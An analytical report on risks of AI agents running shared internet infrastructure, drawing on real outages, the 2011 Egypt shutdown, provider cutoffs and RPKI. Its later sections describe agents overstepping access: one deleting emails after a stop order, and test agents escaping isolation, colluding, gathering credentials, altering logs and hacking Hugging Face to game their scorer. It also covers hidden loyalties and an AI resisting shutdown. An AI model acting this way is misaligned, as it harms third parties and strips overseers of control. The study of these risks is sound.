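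A month earlier, a similar error had done much less damage. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) describes how Cloudflare's automation removed a list of prefixes from a routing rule in Miami. Without the list, the rule matched every internal IPv6 route, so the router announced routes to its neighbours that should have stayed private. In both cases the software treated a missing condition as "everything". This time the automation ran on only one router, and an operator reversed the change after 25 minutes. The router still drew in traffic meant for other companies' networks and at the peak discarded about 12 gigabits of it a second.

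### Settings that skipped the safety checks

The outages that prompted Code Orange had spread faster. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each web request is to come from a bot. The model reads a list of traits, or features, from a file. A database query generates this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine on its network. On 18 November 2025 engineers changed the permissions on the database, and the query began to return duplicate rows. The software on Cloudflare's machines had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file held more than 200, so the software crashed. Cloudflare (2025) called it its worst outage since 2019. Most traffic was flowing again after three hours, and the last services recovered after nearly six.

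Cloudflare's engineers had been making the permissions change gradually, as good practice recommends, but this gave no protection because the query's output went to the whole network. It also made the fault harder to find. The query produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the database it ran on, so websites recovered and then failed again. This looked like an attack, and Cloudflare's status page, which was hosted elsewhere, happened to go down as well.

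On 5 December, Cloudflare engineers were protecting customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, software that many websites use. While gradually increasing how much of each request the company's firewall could inspect, they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool that day, so the engineers turned it off, using a system that sends changes to every server within seconds. They followed the standard procedure for Cloudflare's "killswitch", which disables a misbehaving rule, but nobody had ever used it on an "execute" rule, which runs another set of rules. An older version of Cloudflare's software correctly skipped the rule, then failed when it looked for the rule's results, which did not exist.

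Cloudflare (2025) reports that the outage lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic. The change took about a minute to reach the whole network, and so did its reversal. Fast propagation therefore sped up the repair, and nearly all of the 25 minutes were spent finding out what was wrong.

Cloudflare already used staged rollouts for new versions of its software. It tried each version first on its employees' traffic and then on a growing share of customers, and reversed it automatically if errors rose. Changes to settings skipped this safer process, and Code Orange was meant to extend it to them.

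### The AWS outage of 20 October 2025

At AWS, several copies of one program interfered with one another and brought down DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. DynamoDB uses DNS to spread requests across its machines. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the DNS Planner plans which machines should receive traffic, and three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, carry out the plans. The copies run independently in separate locations so that the work can continue if one fails.

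Late on 19 October, Pacific time, one Enactor fell unusually far behind. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it reached the main DynamoDB address for northern Virginia, a second Enactor had installed a much newer plan there. The slow Enactor overwrote that plan with its old one. The second Enactor then ran its routine clean-up of long-outdated plans and deleted that old plan, which was now in use. The deletion emptied the DNS record for the address and left the system in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

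A single Enactor could not have caused this failure, because it took two to overwrite and delete the active plan. The redundancy protected AWS against losing a machine but exposed it to a fault in how the copies worked together.

Engineers restored the DNS records in under three hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them, and when it tried to reconnect to them all, its attempts timed out and joined a growing queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers eventually slowed the incoming work and restarted parts of the system selectively. Later, new virtual machines came into service before their network settings had arrived. Automatic health checks wrongly marked some equipment as broken and removed it from use, until engineers turned off the automatic failover.

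The outage mostly stayed in one region. Running virtual machines were unharmed, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables elsewhere could still use those copies. But for about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, another AWS database service, could not use one common type of login in any region, because Redshift relied on a system in northern Virginia to check it. AWS afterwards disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault.

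### Microsoft's outage of 12 and 13 November 2026

Microsoft's outage came from a faulty change that had gone through a staged rollout, so staged rollouts may not solve the problem. In July 2026 Microsoft began installing a fix on the gateway servers that sit in front of Microsoft 365. Microsoft deployed it worldwide over several weeks, and it ran for more than three months without trouble, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). The fix contained a defect that could exhaust a server's processor and memory under heavy load. The defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft had run most of its load tests on weaker ones (Constantin, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, 2026).

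Microsoft (2026) lists three conditions that exposed the defect on 12 November: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the gateways that serve Exchange Online, the company's email service, and North American use was at its peak. Normally the gateways could have handled all three together. When a server stopped responding, the system sent its traffic to the others, as designed, so each failure made the next more likely. If 100 servers share a load equally, losing 14 raises the load on each of the rest by 16%, and losing 80 multiplies it by five. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports that more than 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive at the worst point, and that traffic then moved to other regions and overloaded servers there too. According to Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover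 from massive outage*, a separate fault disabled the barriers that should have kept the failure within one part of the gateway.

Microsoft could not fix the outage by undoing its latest change, because the defect was months old. Servers that came back online failed again under the backlog of traffic. Engineers had to write a new update, take groups of servers out of service and restart them with the update installed. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes and describes problems in more than 70 countries. Some British hospitals cancelled operations.

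### What part AI played

None of these companies has attributed its outage to an AI agent. Microsoft called the cause of its outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI", and Cloudflare and AWS trace theirs to ordinary programs and to changes made by engineers. Cloudflare's November outage involved a machine-learning model, but only because the oversized file was meant for it, and the model was not used to make decisions about the network. These outages are evidence about centralised automation, so anything they suggest about AI agents is an inference.

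AI may have contributed indirectly to some of the other outages that month. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that AI models had found thousands of software flaws in the preceding months, and that the US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the week's disruptions on companies patching at a much larger scale than before. The evidence for that explanation is stronger for some outages than for others. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?*, Clayton directly tied the failure of a National Security Agency network to such patching, but Microsoft had not said what its July fix was for.

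Pressure to patch quickly works against staged rollouts. IBTimes UK reports that one urgent fix at Microsoft took five to six days to reach all the company's servers, and that a senior Microsoft manager now wants urgent security fixes deployed safely worldwide within an hour of detection. If Microsoft achieves this, its staged rollouts will have far less time to reveal a fault.

### What carries over to an AI operator

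These errors reached so far because of the control planes. If an AI agent had sent Cloudflare's faulty February request with the same credentials, the API would have returned the same list, and the same prefixes would have disappeared. An engineer typing the request by hand could have caused the same outage. The objection therefore applies to any operator with that much access, including an AI, and replacing the AI with a script or a person would not answer it.

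Whether one operator's error would reach everything at once depends on how changes are rolled out. One AI system could hold credentials for a whole network and still change one router at a time, as Cloudflare's automation did in Miami, so not every error would strike everywhere immediately. But a careful rollout catches only faults that appear during the rollout, so a fault that stays dormant ends up on every server, as happened in Microsoft's outage.

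The largest step in the inference is from failures at one provider to simultaneous failures at several. In each of these outages, the original mistake lay within one company's systems. ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained* describes the failure of Azure's CDN in late October 2025, about a week after the AWS outage, when a bad configuration got past Microsoft's safeguards. A business that used both AWS and Azure could have moved its work from one to the other each time. A vendor's agent with live credentials at both might make the same mistake at both at about the same time. No outage has shown whether this would happen, because no agent is known to have had such access.

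These outages cannot show how often automation fails, because companies rarely say how many automated changes went through safely in the same month. Famous human mistakes are likewise a poor guide to how often engineers fail.

### What an agent able to reason might have caught

February's error is the easiest to imagine an agent catching. Customers regularly ask Cloudflare to remove prefixes, but it would be strange for all of them to ask on the same afternoon. An agent that looked at the list before acting would have had good reason to stop. One more line of code could have made an ordinary program stop too, if the list was longer than, say, 50 prefixes. The advantage of an agent is that nobody needs to think of the limit beforehand.

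An agent might also have helped in Cloudflare's other two outages. In November it could have noticed that the failures came and went at the same times as the database regenerated a file, which it did every five minutes. In December it could have read the killswitch code before using the killswitch on a new type of rule. Cloudflare describes the bug as a "straightforward error", and AI models are now good at finding such errors. But this is hindsight, and in November the agent would have seen the same signs that led experienced engineers to suspect an attack. It might have spent the first hour defending against one.

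At AWS, reasoning could have made matters worse. The slow Enactor acted on a check that was out of date. If an agent takes two minutes to read the logs, form a plan and carry it out, the system can change during those two minutes, whereas a simple program might take a fraction of a second. The agent could check again just before it acts, but the Enactor's designers could have added the same step and did not.

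There was less to catch on the day of Microsoft's outage, because nobody gave a wrong instruction. A good reviewer, human or AI, might have asked in July why the load tests used weaker machines than the ones in service. By November, the useful decision would have been to stop moving traffic onto servers that were about to fail, which meant turning off the mechanism that normally keeps the service running. An agent might have done this sooner than Microsoft's engineers did, but doing it by mistake during an ordinary fault would have caused an outage.

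### Unfamiliar actions and shared misjudgements

A fixed program does a small number of things, and engineers can test each of them. They may miss one, as Cloudflare did in February, but they can write a test for it afterwards. An AI agent can combine commands in a sequence that nobody has tried on that network before. In December's outage, engineers followed the procedure for a killswitch that had worked several times before, but they used it in a new way and triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. An agent with broad permissions could use familiar tools in new ways many times a day.

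People sometimes have to improvise too. When AWS's server-management system became stuck, engineers had no procedure to follow and tried several remedies before one worked. An agent that could only follow tested procedures would have been no use then. But the freedom to improvise, which makes an agent more useful than a script in an emergency, also makes its actions harder to test beforehand.

Copies of one model could also make the same misjudgement at every company that uses them, which separate teams of engineers are unlikely to do on the same night. The servers in Microsoft's outage failed one after another because they ran the same faulty code under similar conditions, and a flaw in a model's training could similarly lead its copies to make the same bad decisions.

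This weakens a common safeguard, in which one agent checks another's work. Suppose an agent proposes a bad change once in every 1,000, and a reviewer with unrelated weaknesses misses one bad change in ten. One change in 10,000 would then be a bad one that gets through. If the reviewer is instead a copy of the same model, and it shares the misjudgement in half of the cases and misses a tenth of the rest, it misses 55% of the bad changes. At 190,000 changes a day, the pace of Verizon's scripts, about 105 bad changes would get through each day instead of 19. These rates are invented, but they show that the benefit of a second opinion depends on how independent it is of the first.

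The outages provide some evidence that variety helps. Cloudflare was replacing its older traffic software with a version written in a different programming language, and the December error did not occur in the new version. Microsoft ran two gateway systems of different designs, and Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered earlier than email because they could move to the other one. Variety also carried some risk, because an automatic move of Teams traffic between the two gateways had helped to overload the email servers in the first place. Operators might get a similar benefit by using models from different developers to propose and review changes. That would help only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, and models trained on much of the same text may share more mistakes than expected, even if they come from different developers.

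## The objection that whoever directs the system would hold too much power

Critics who raise this objection worry about what the AI system's owner, a government or an intruder could do with it, even if it works exactly as designed. Models from different developers may catch one another's mistakes, but they give much less protection against a harmful order that all of them are built to obey.

Engineers worried about a few parties controlling the internet long before AI agents existed. Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518, 2023) defines an internet function as centralised when one party, or a small group, has exclusive power to watch it, control it or charge others for using it. Nottingham distinguishes this from a single point of failure, which engineers know how to fix. A company can spread a service over a hundred sites so that one cut cable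 doesn't stop it, yet still have sole control over who may use it. An AI system could likewise run on machines in many countries while a single organisation directs it.

### What someone could do with the system

According to Nottingham, a party that nobody can avoid gains two advantages. It can see what people do (the "panopticon effect") and shape or block it (the "chokepoint effect"). Someone directing an AI system with live credentials across shared infrastructure could use these advantages in several ways.

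| Action | Effect | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off a customer | The customer's websites and internal systems stop working | The customer can move to another provider, if it has copies of its data |
| Cut off a country | People there lose contact with services abroad, and the reverse | Networks and cables outside the system's control |
| Slow a service down | Users give up on it, often without suspecting interference | Outside measurements, though ordinary congestion looks similar |
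| Redirect traffic | It passes through a network of the director's choosing, or never arrives | Other networks' filters |
| Observe traffic | The director learns who contacts whom, and when | Encryption hides the content from networks, but CDNs usually decrypt it to do their work |
| Favour some services | Rivals lose users because they seem slower or less reliable | Competition law, if somebody can prove what happened |
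| Threaten any of these | The target gives way and no outage occurs | Publicity, if the target speaks up |

A company would probably be most tempted by less visible actions, such as favouring its own products, because customers who noticed a cut-off might leave. A government could order the owner to act without owning the system itself. An intruder who took over the account staff use to instruct the system would have no customers to lose, and would have as much control as the owner until somebody noticed.

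Threats may be the hardest of these uses to detect, because they leave nothing in the system's logs. A threat is more convincing if the target believes that whoever makes it can carry it out quickly and reverse it afterwards. Vendors of AI operations agents advertise both abilities.

### Employees who refuse, delay or leak

Many of these actions currently require employees to cooperate. Engineers have to carry them out, lawyers have to approve them, and support staff have to explain them to customers. Any of these people can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist, and a manager who expects that may never give the order.

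*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the general argument that a small group could use AI to seize a state. People who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, such as soldiers to hold buildings and officials to keep ministries running. If AI systems can do that work and obey whoever is in charge, soldiers and officials can no longer stop a coup by refusing to take part. Davidson also discusses the paper in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025).

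The paper describes several routes to this outcome. A leader could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI project could build a hidden loyalty into a model, and the model would pass its safety tests and later follow that person's orders. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion and hacking.

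A hidden loyalty would be especially serious for infrastructure. Operators that run separate copies of a vendor's agent, each with its own keys, might believe that nobody could command every copy. But someone at the vendor could do so if they had trained the model to follow a secret instruction.

Only the part of the argument about staff carries over, because control of routers and cloud accounts would not by itself give anyone control of an army. Suppose an abusive order needs 20 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or leaking it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses or leaks is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. If an AI system does most of the work and the order needs only three people, the chance falls to about 14%. Real employees influence one another, so a refusal may encourage others to refuse, or a dismissal may silence a whole team, but there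 are still fewer chances for someone to object when the order needs fewer people.

Ordinary automation has already removed much of this check. Verizon's scripts run without individual approval, and one administrator can often suspend a customer's account. AI would make the most difference to actions that need judgement over a long period. Someone who wanted to slow down a country's opposition newspapers for a year would need people to pick the targets, respond when readers found ways round the interference, and answer complaints, all of which a capable agent could do instead.

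Employees can also be a danger, since an intruder can bribe or blackmail an engineer, and an engineer can spy on a former partner. An AI system with narrow permissions would remove some of those opportunities. Readers of the coup paper have argued that anyone hoping to gain power through an AI system would have to trust it with the work and could not easily use people to check it, so a system with its own aims could take the power instead.

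### Egypt's shutdown in 2011

Just after midnight in Cairo on 28 January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, most of Egypt disappeared from the internet. About 2,500 of the country's 2,928 visible prefixes vanished within 20 minutes, and little more than an hour later only 176 were left, according to a summary of the measurements by Lantern, which makes anti-censorship software. RIPE NCC's *Analysis of Egyptian Internet outage 27th January* records the same burst of withdrawals. The outage lasted more than five days. When it ended, over 2,500 prefixes returned in less than half an hour.

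The government did not own most of these networks. In the Los Angeles Times' *Egyptian government shuts off nearly all Internet service*, an analyst named Cowie, whose company Renesys monitored internet routing, said that private companies ran them and apparently "got a call and so they turned it off". *Urgent*, a message to a mailing list on internet rights, notes that providers disappeared a few minutes apart and concludes that they must already have given the government access to their routers. The timing fits either account, since an official phoning providers one by one would have produced much the same pattern.

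Vodafone, one of Egypt's mobile operators, said that the law required it to suspend service in the areas the authorities chose. It also argued that complying had limited the damage. According to its statement, quoted in Capacity Media's *Egypt cuts internet in attempt to silence protests*, the authorities could have closed its network themselves, and service would then have taken much longer to restore.

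When Egypt's government ordered an internet shutdown in 2011, nearly every provider went offline within the hour, so the case is poor evidence that staff refusal protects anyone against a determined government. An AI system would not have made the shutdown much faster. But one smaller provider, Noor, could stay online for several more days because it ran its own network. If one AI system had operated every network in Egypt, the government would have had to persuade or coerce only the company that directed it.

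Experts told The Independent that Egypt could have kept places such as military facilities online during the shutdown, although they did not yet know whether it had. A government using an AI system could choose much more precisely whom to disconnect, and people who kept their connections would have less reason to protest.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

In 2025 Microsoft used its control of infrastructure against part of a state. On 6 August The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to store recordings of phone calls it had collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced that the law firm Covington & Burling would review the allegations.

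On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence for parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Smith said the decision did not affect Microsoft's work protecting Israel's cybersecurity.

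The Israeli military did not respond to The Guardian's request for comment, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* states that the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the services complied with the terms, but does not describe any reply.

People outside the chain of command played a large part in this outcome. Smith thanked The Guardian, which had sources with information that Microsoft could not get without looking at its customer's data. Employees had also raised concerns, and The New Arab reports that a dozen were fired or arrested after protests over the company's involvement in the war. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell how much the protests affected the decision, but the company later gave staff a way to report such concerns anonymously. If AI agents had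 done these employees' jobs, fewer people could have protested or used that channel.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called Microsoft's decision a positive step. Many people would agree, and a rule that barred all providers from cutting off customers would have prevented it. Still, one company judged a defence ministry's conduct and switched off its services without going to court. Smith argued that Microsoft is a company, not a government, and decides what to sell and to whom. That argument becomes less reassuring as customers have fewer alternative providers.

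### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and crimes against humanity, depends on American technology for much of its daily work. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider.

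Microsoft disputes this. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that Smith told journalists Microsoft had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft said it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services". Both sides therefore accept that Khan lost access but disagree about who cut it off.

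British MPs pressed Microsoft on this in February 2026. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records Hugh Milward, a vice-president of the company, saying that the court made the decision, since each customer controls its own users' access. Martin Wrigley MP replied that Khan had no reason to give up his account, and that Microsoft had to follow the sanctions. These accounts could both be accurate, as the court may have disconnected Khan itself for fear that Microsoft would otherwise have to do something worse.

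That fear would have been reasonable. Americans who provide services to a person under these sanctions risk up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. The sanctions' terms are vague, so companies may also do more than the law requires, which lawyers call overcompliance. An AI system told to avoid any risk of violating sanctions could make overcompliance much worse, because it could check every customer against a new sanctions list and disconnect doubtful ones within minutes. Microsoft and the court had been in talks about Khan since February.

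The US government says the International Criminal Court exceeds its mandate by pursuing officials of countries that have not joined it, such as Israel and the United States. The court calls the US sanctions against it an attack on its independence. *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president* (Corder, 2026) reports that the sanctions now cover nine of the court's 18 judges and four current or former members of the prosecutor's office.

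The International Criminal Court announced in October 2025 that it was replacing Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, open-source software from a German state-owned company, but months later it was still using other Microsoft products. In September 2026 the legal scholar Benjamin Thorne discussed the court's dependence on American technology with Anderson (2026) in *US sanctions*, and suggested that the US administration may see the court as an "institutional pilot". By then the US government was reportedly preparing sanctions on the whole court. In *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC*, Aliyeva relays a defence lawyer's claim that Microsoft had already stopped working with the court, but the claim came through the Russian state news agency TASS, and neither Microsoft nor the court has confirmed it.

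### A safeguard that gives power to its keepers

Engineers sometimes respond to abuse by adding an authority that everyone can trust. One example is RPKI, a system of signed records of who may announce which IP address prefix. If routers had checked such records in 2008, they could have rejected Pakistan Telecom's false route to YouTube. But adding an authority like this can also create a new source of power.

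The records form a hierarchy in which regional registries certify the addresses held by large internet providers, which can in turn certify those of their customers. *On the Risk of Misbehaving RPKI Authorities* (Cooper, Heilman and colleagues, 2013) examines what would happen if one of these authorities made a mistake, was hacked or came under government pressure. It compares the authority to a landlord who can evict a tenant without going to court. The address holder has little recourse, because only bodies higher up the same branch of the hierarchy can sign for those addresses. A website in a similar dispute with the company that certifies its identity can switch to another company.

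Suppose a provider has a record for a block of 4,096 addresses, and one of its customers has a separate record for 1,024 of them. If the customer's record disappears, routers check the customer's route against the provider's record, which covers the same addresses but names a different network. They therefore classify the route as invalid rather than merely unsigned. Each network then handles the invalid route according to its own policy.

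| What a network does with invalid routes | If another network falsely announces part of a customer's block | If an authority removes the customer's record |
|---|---|---|
| Drops them | The customer stays reachable | The customer becomes unreachable |
| Uses them when it has no valid route for the same prefix | Traffic can go to the false route | The customer usually stays reachable |

Cooper and colleagues could not find a policy that protected customers in both situations. The networks that best defend themselves against false routes also give RPKI authorities the most power.

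An authority can aim this power quite precisely. Cooper and colleagues found that it could often target one holder several levels below it and leave the others alone. It would then avoid the complaints that might deter it if it had to disrupt hundreds of networks to reach one. It could also affect networks in other countries. Because the North American registry certifies the American company Sprint, it could affect networks in Europe and the Middle East, where people have no say in how the registry is run. The power is still less exact than seizing a domain name, because networks generally don't accept routes for blocks of fewer than 256 addresses.

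Cooper and colleagues were analysing what RPKI's design allowed, not reporting abuse. In 2013 RPKI held at most about 1,400 route authorisations, less than 1% of the number they expected it to hold eventually. They also considered the system worth having because it could prevent most of the routing attacks seen until then.

Later researchers have tried to reduce the authorities' power while keeping the protection. Heilman, Cooper and colleagues (2014), in *From the Consent of the Routed*, built tools to detect changes that could take a prefix offline, and proposed ways to make the authorities' actions more visible. Shrishak and Shulman (2020), in *Limiting the Power of RPKI Authorities*, proposed requiring several registries to agree before a change takes effect. Other organisations would then have the chance to refuse a change, as employees do inside a company.

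*Implications of Security Enhancements and Interventions for Core Internet Infrastructure* (Goldberg and Forrest, 2014) finds the same pattern in DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS records. In both systems, the hierarchy that prevents forgery also gives those at the top a point of control. An AI system with a registry's signing keys would have this control even if it never operated a router. A central authority to supervise AI operators would raise the same problem, because someone would have to direct that authority.

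### Whether law, contracts and competition are enough

Providers can already do most of the things in the table of possible actions, but they rarely do the worst of them. Defenders of the present arrangement say that law, contracts and the fear of losing customers restrain providers, and would also restrain one that used AI. Milward told the MPs that a company that willingly cut off its customers would soon have no business. Microsoft has also promised in its contracts to defend government customers in American courts, and it sells a version of Azure that can run disconnected for a time.

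These restraints probably explain why a large cloud company does not hold its customers to ransom, but they work less well when the pressure comes from a government. Vodafone cited Egyptian law as its reason for complying. Milward's promise to go to court would help a customer only if the judges ruled in its favour, and perhaps only after months without service.

Contracts have a related weakness, because the provider usually interprets its own terms first. Microsoft decided that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms and acted on that decision while an outside review was still under way. Microsoft gave its reasons in public, but an AI system could apply the same terms to thousands of customers a day, and a law firm would review few of those cases.

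Competition protects customers best when they can leave. Nottingham treats the ability to switch providers as a central check on centralisation. The Israeli unit reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon, which also meant that Microsoft's refusal might not stop the surveillance. The ICC has found leaving much harder after decades of reliance on a few suppliers. Switching between competing providers would not help if both had given the same AI system control of their infrastructure, because that system's vendor could cut customers off from both.

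Nottingham does not think all centralisation is harmful. DNS needs a single root so that names mean the same thing everywhere, and a central body can be easier for the public to watch than hundreds of small ones. ICANN includes representatives of governments, operators and users. Nottingham thinks this form of governance suits only very limited functions and is vulnerable to capture by the interests it is meant to govern. An AI system that ran routing, DNS and cloud accounts together would have a much broader function.

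Courts, regulators and customers also need to know what happened before they can respond. A complete shutdown is obvious, but a 10% slowdown in a rival's service is not, and the proof often comes from an employee. Replacing employees with AI therefore weakens the outside restraints as well as the internal one. Complete logs of the system's orders and actions could make up for some of this, and might be more reliable than an engineer's memory, if someone other than the director kept them.

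AI developers could restore part of the lost check by training models to refuse abusive orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against such misuse, audits for hidden loyalties, and the use of several independent suppliers for critical government systems. A model that refused reliably might be a stronger check than a frightened workforce. But anyone able to retrain or replace the model could remove its refusals. The model would also need to know a great deal about the world outside the network, because the same command can disconnect a criminal's server or a newspaper's. If it refused too readily, it could block a lawful order in an emergency.

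## The objection that the AI system might act against its operators

A model trained to refuse abusive orders will sometimes disobey the people in charge of it. The objection known as loss of control is that an AI system running shared infrastructure might also disobey in ways nobody wanted, by pursuing a goal its operators never meant to give it and resisting correction.

### The argument in steps

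If an operator tells an AI system to keep the number of outage alarms as low as possible, the system could do so by repairing faults or by making the alarms less sensitive. Engineers who noticed that it had made the alarms less sensitive would want to change its instructions or switch it off, and more alarms would then sound. Stopping the engineers would therefore serve the system's goal, although nobody intended it to do that or to make the alarms less sensitive.

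Control of infrastructure would help with almost any goal of this kind. The system could use cloud accounts to run more copies of itself. Monitoring software determines what the system's overseers see. Engineers trying to intervene would have to reach the equipment, and one another, over networks that the system operates. Writers on AI safety use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that systems with very different goals would find the same means useful.

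For this to end in a loss of control, five things have to be true:

1. The system has a goal its operators did not intend, because of bad instructions or because of its training.
2. Controlling infrastructure would help it achieve that goal.
3. It works this out and acts on it, even against its operators' wishes.
4. It is capable enough to succeed.
5. The operators notice too late, or cannot stop it at a price they are willing to pay.

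Few people dispute that training can produce modest unintended goals. OpenAI acknowledges that all current frontier language models engage in "reward hacking", which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

There is much less agreement about whether a system would go on to seek control. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026) takes the danger seriously but thinks the usual argument has a hidden assumption that an AI would be fixed on a single narrow goal. Critics of the essay replied that they had argued for this at length rather than assuming it.

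Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is more worried about capability. In September 2026 he warned that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that security experts doubted this was feasible. Their doubts concern an AI that has to take over other people's computers. An AI that directly controlled internet infrastructure would already have access to the networks it ran, so it could do great damage there with much less skill.

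Others think developers can keep such systems in check. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said the problem is probably "as simple as engineering", according to Big Technology's *Here's Everything OpenAI's Bots (And Others) Have Hacked Or Considered Hacking*.

### Access that the operator has granted

An intruder's attempt to get in often leaves traces, such as failed logins or unfamiliar accounts. An AI system that controls the infrastructure already holds valid credentials, so its harmful commands would pass the same checks as its helpful ones. When Cloudflare's clean-up task took down about 1,100 customer prefixes in February 2026, it used access that engineers had given it.

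The commands would also look ordinary. An engineer who sees a withdrawn prefix in the log can't tell from that alone whether the system was preparing for maintenance or cutting off a team that planned to shut it down. If the system issued commands at the rate of Verizon's scripts, the withdrawal would be one of 190,000 commands that day.

A company can remove an intruder without losing anything it needs, but shutting down the AI system would also remove what runs its network. Traffic may keep flowing for a while, because data planes can work without their control planes, but nobody will repair the next fault until people take over. The longer the AI has been in charge, the fewer people will remember how to do that work. Managers would therefore be reluctant to shut the system down because of one odd log entry.

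A much smaller case shows how granted access can go wrong. Summer Yue, who leads alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent to suggest changes to her inbox and wait for her approval. Instead it erased hundreds of emails, and it continued after she told it from her phone to stop, until she ran to her computer and shut it down, according to Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026). Yue could at least see the damage and reach the machine, and her email didn't depend on the agent to work.

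An operator that grants access knows that the system exists, can log what it does, and can revoke its credentials. The operator would lose these advantages if the system had collected other credentials or tampered with the logs. Agents at OpenAI did both in the summer of 2026.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it in an environment that it had tried to isolate from the internet, and turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

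OpenAI wrote a technical report, and two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

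The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. In under 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access in several parts of the company's infrastructure.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | During training on a spreadsheet task, an agent tries to get round the block on internet access and fails |
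| 26 May | Other agents reach the internet; around this time an OpenAI team sees some of the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the hacking test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that someone has administrator access to an internal service, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
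| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face, which then locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives a new alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |

The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came eight days after the first compromise, and it concerned separate activity inside OpenAI's systems. On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks from the activity its staff saw in late May to understand what was happening, and it concedes that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

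The attack had mostly died down by the time Hugging Face ended it. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some unrelated process killed them.

### What the agents were after

The agents were trying to get a passing score. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI has never seen a model solve. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up in the agents' messages. The agents soon worked out how to generate the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scoring software to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had got by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

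This is good evidence for the early steps of the argument. The agents started with a goal as small as a test score and collected passwords, computing resources and administrator rights that might be useful. An AI-run analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer and 66 as having a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials, but the investigators had no time to check these labels carefully.

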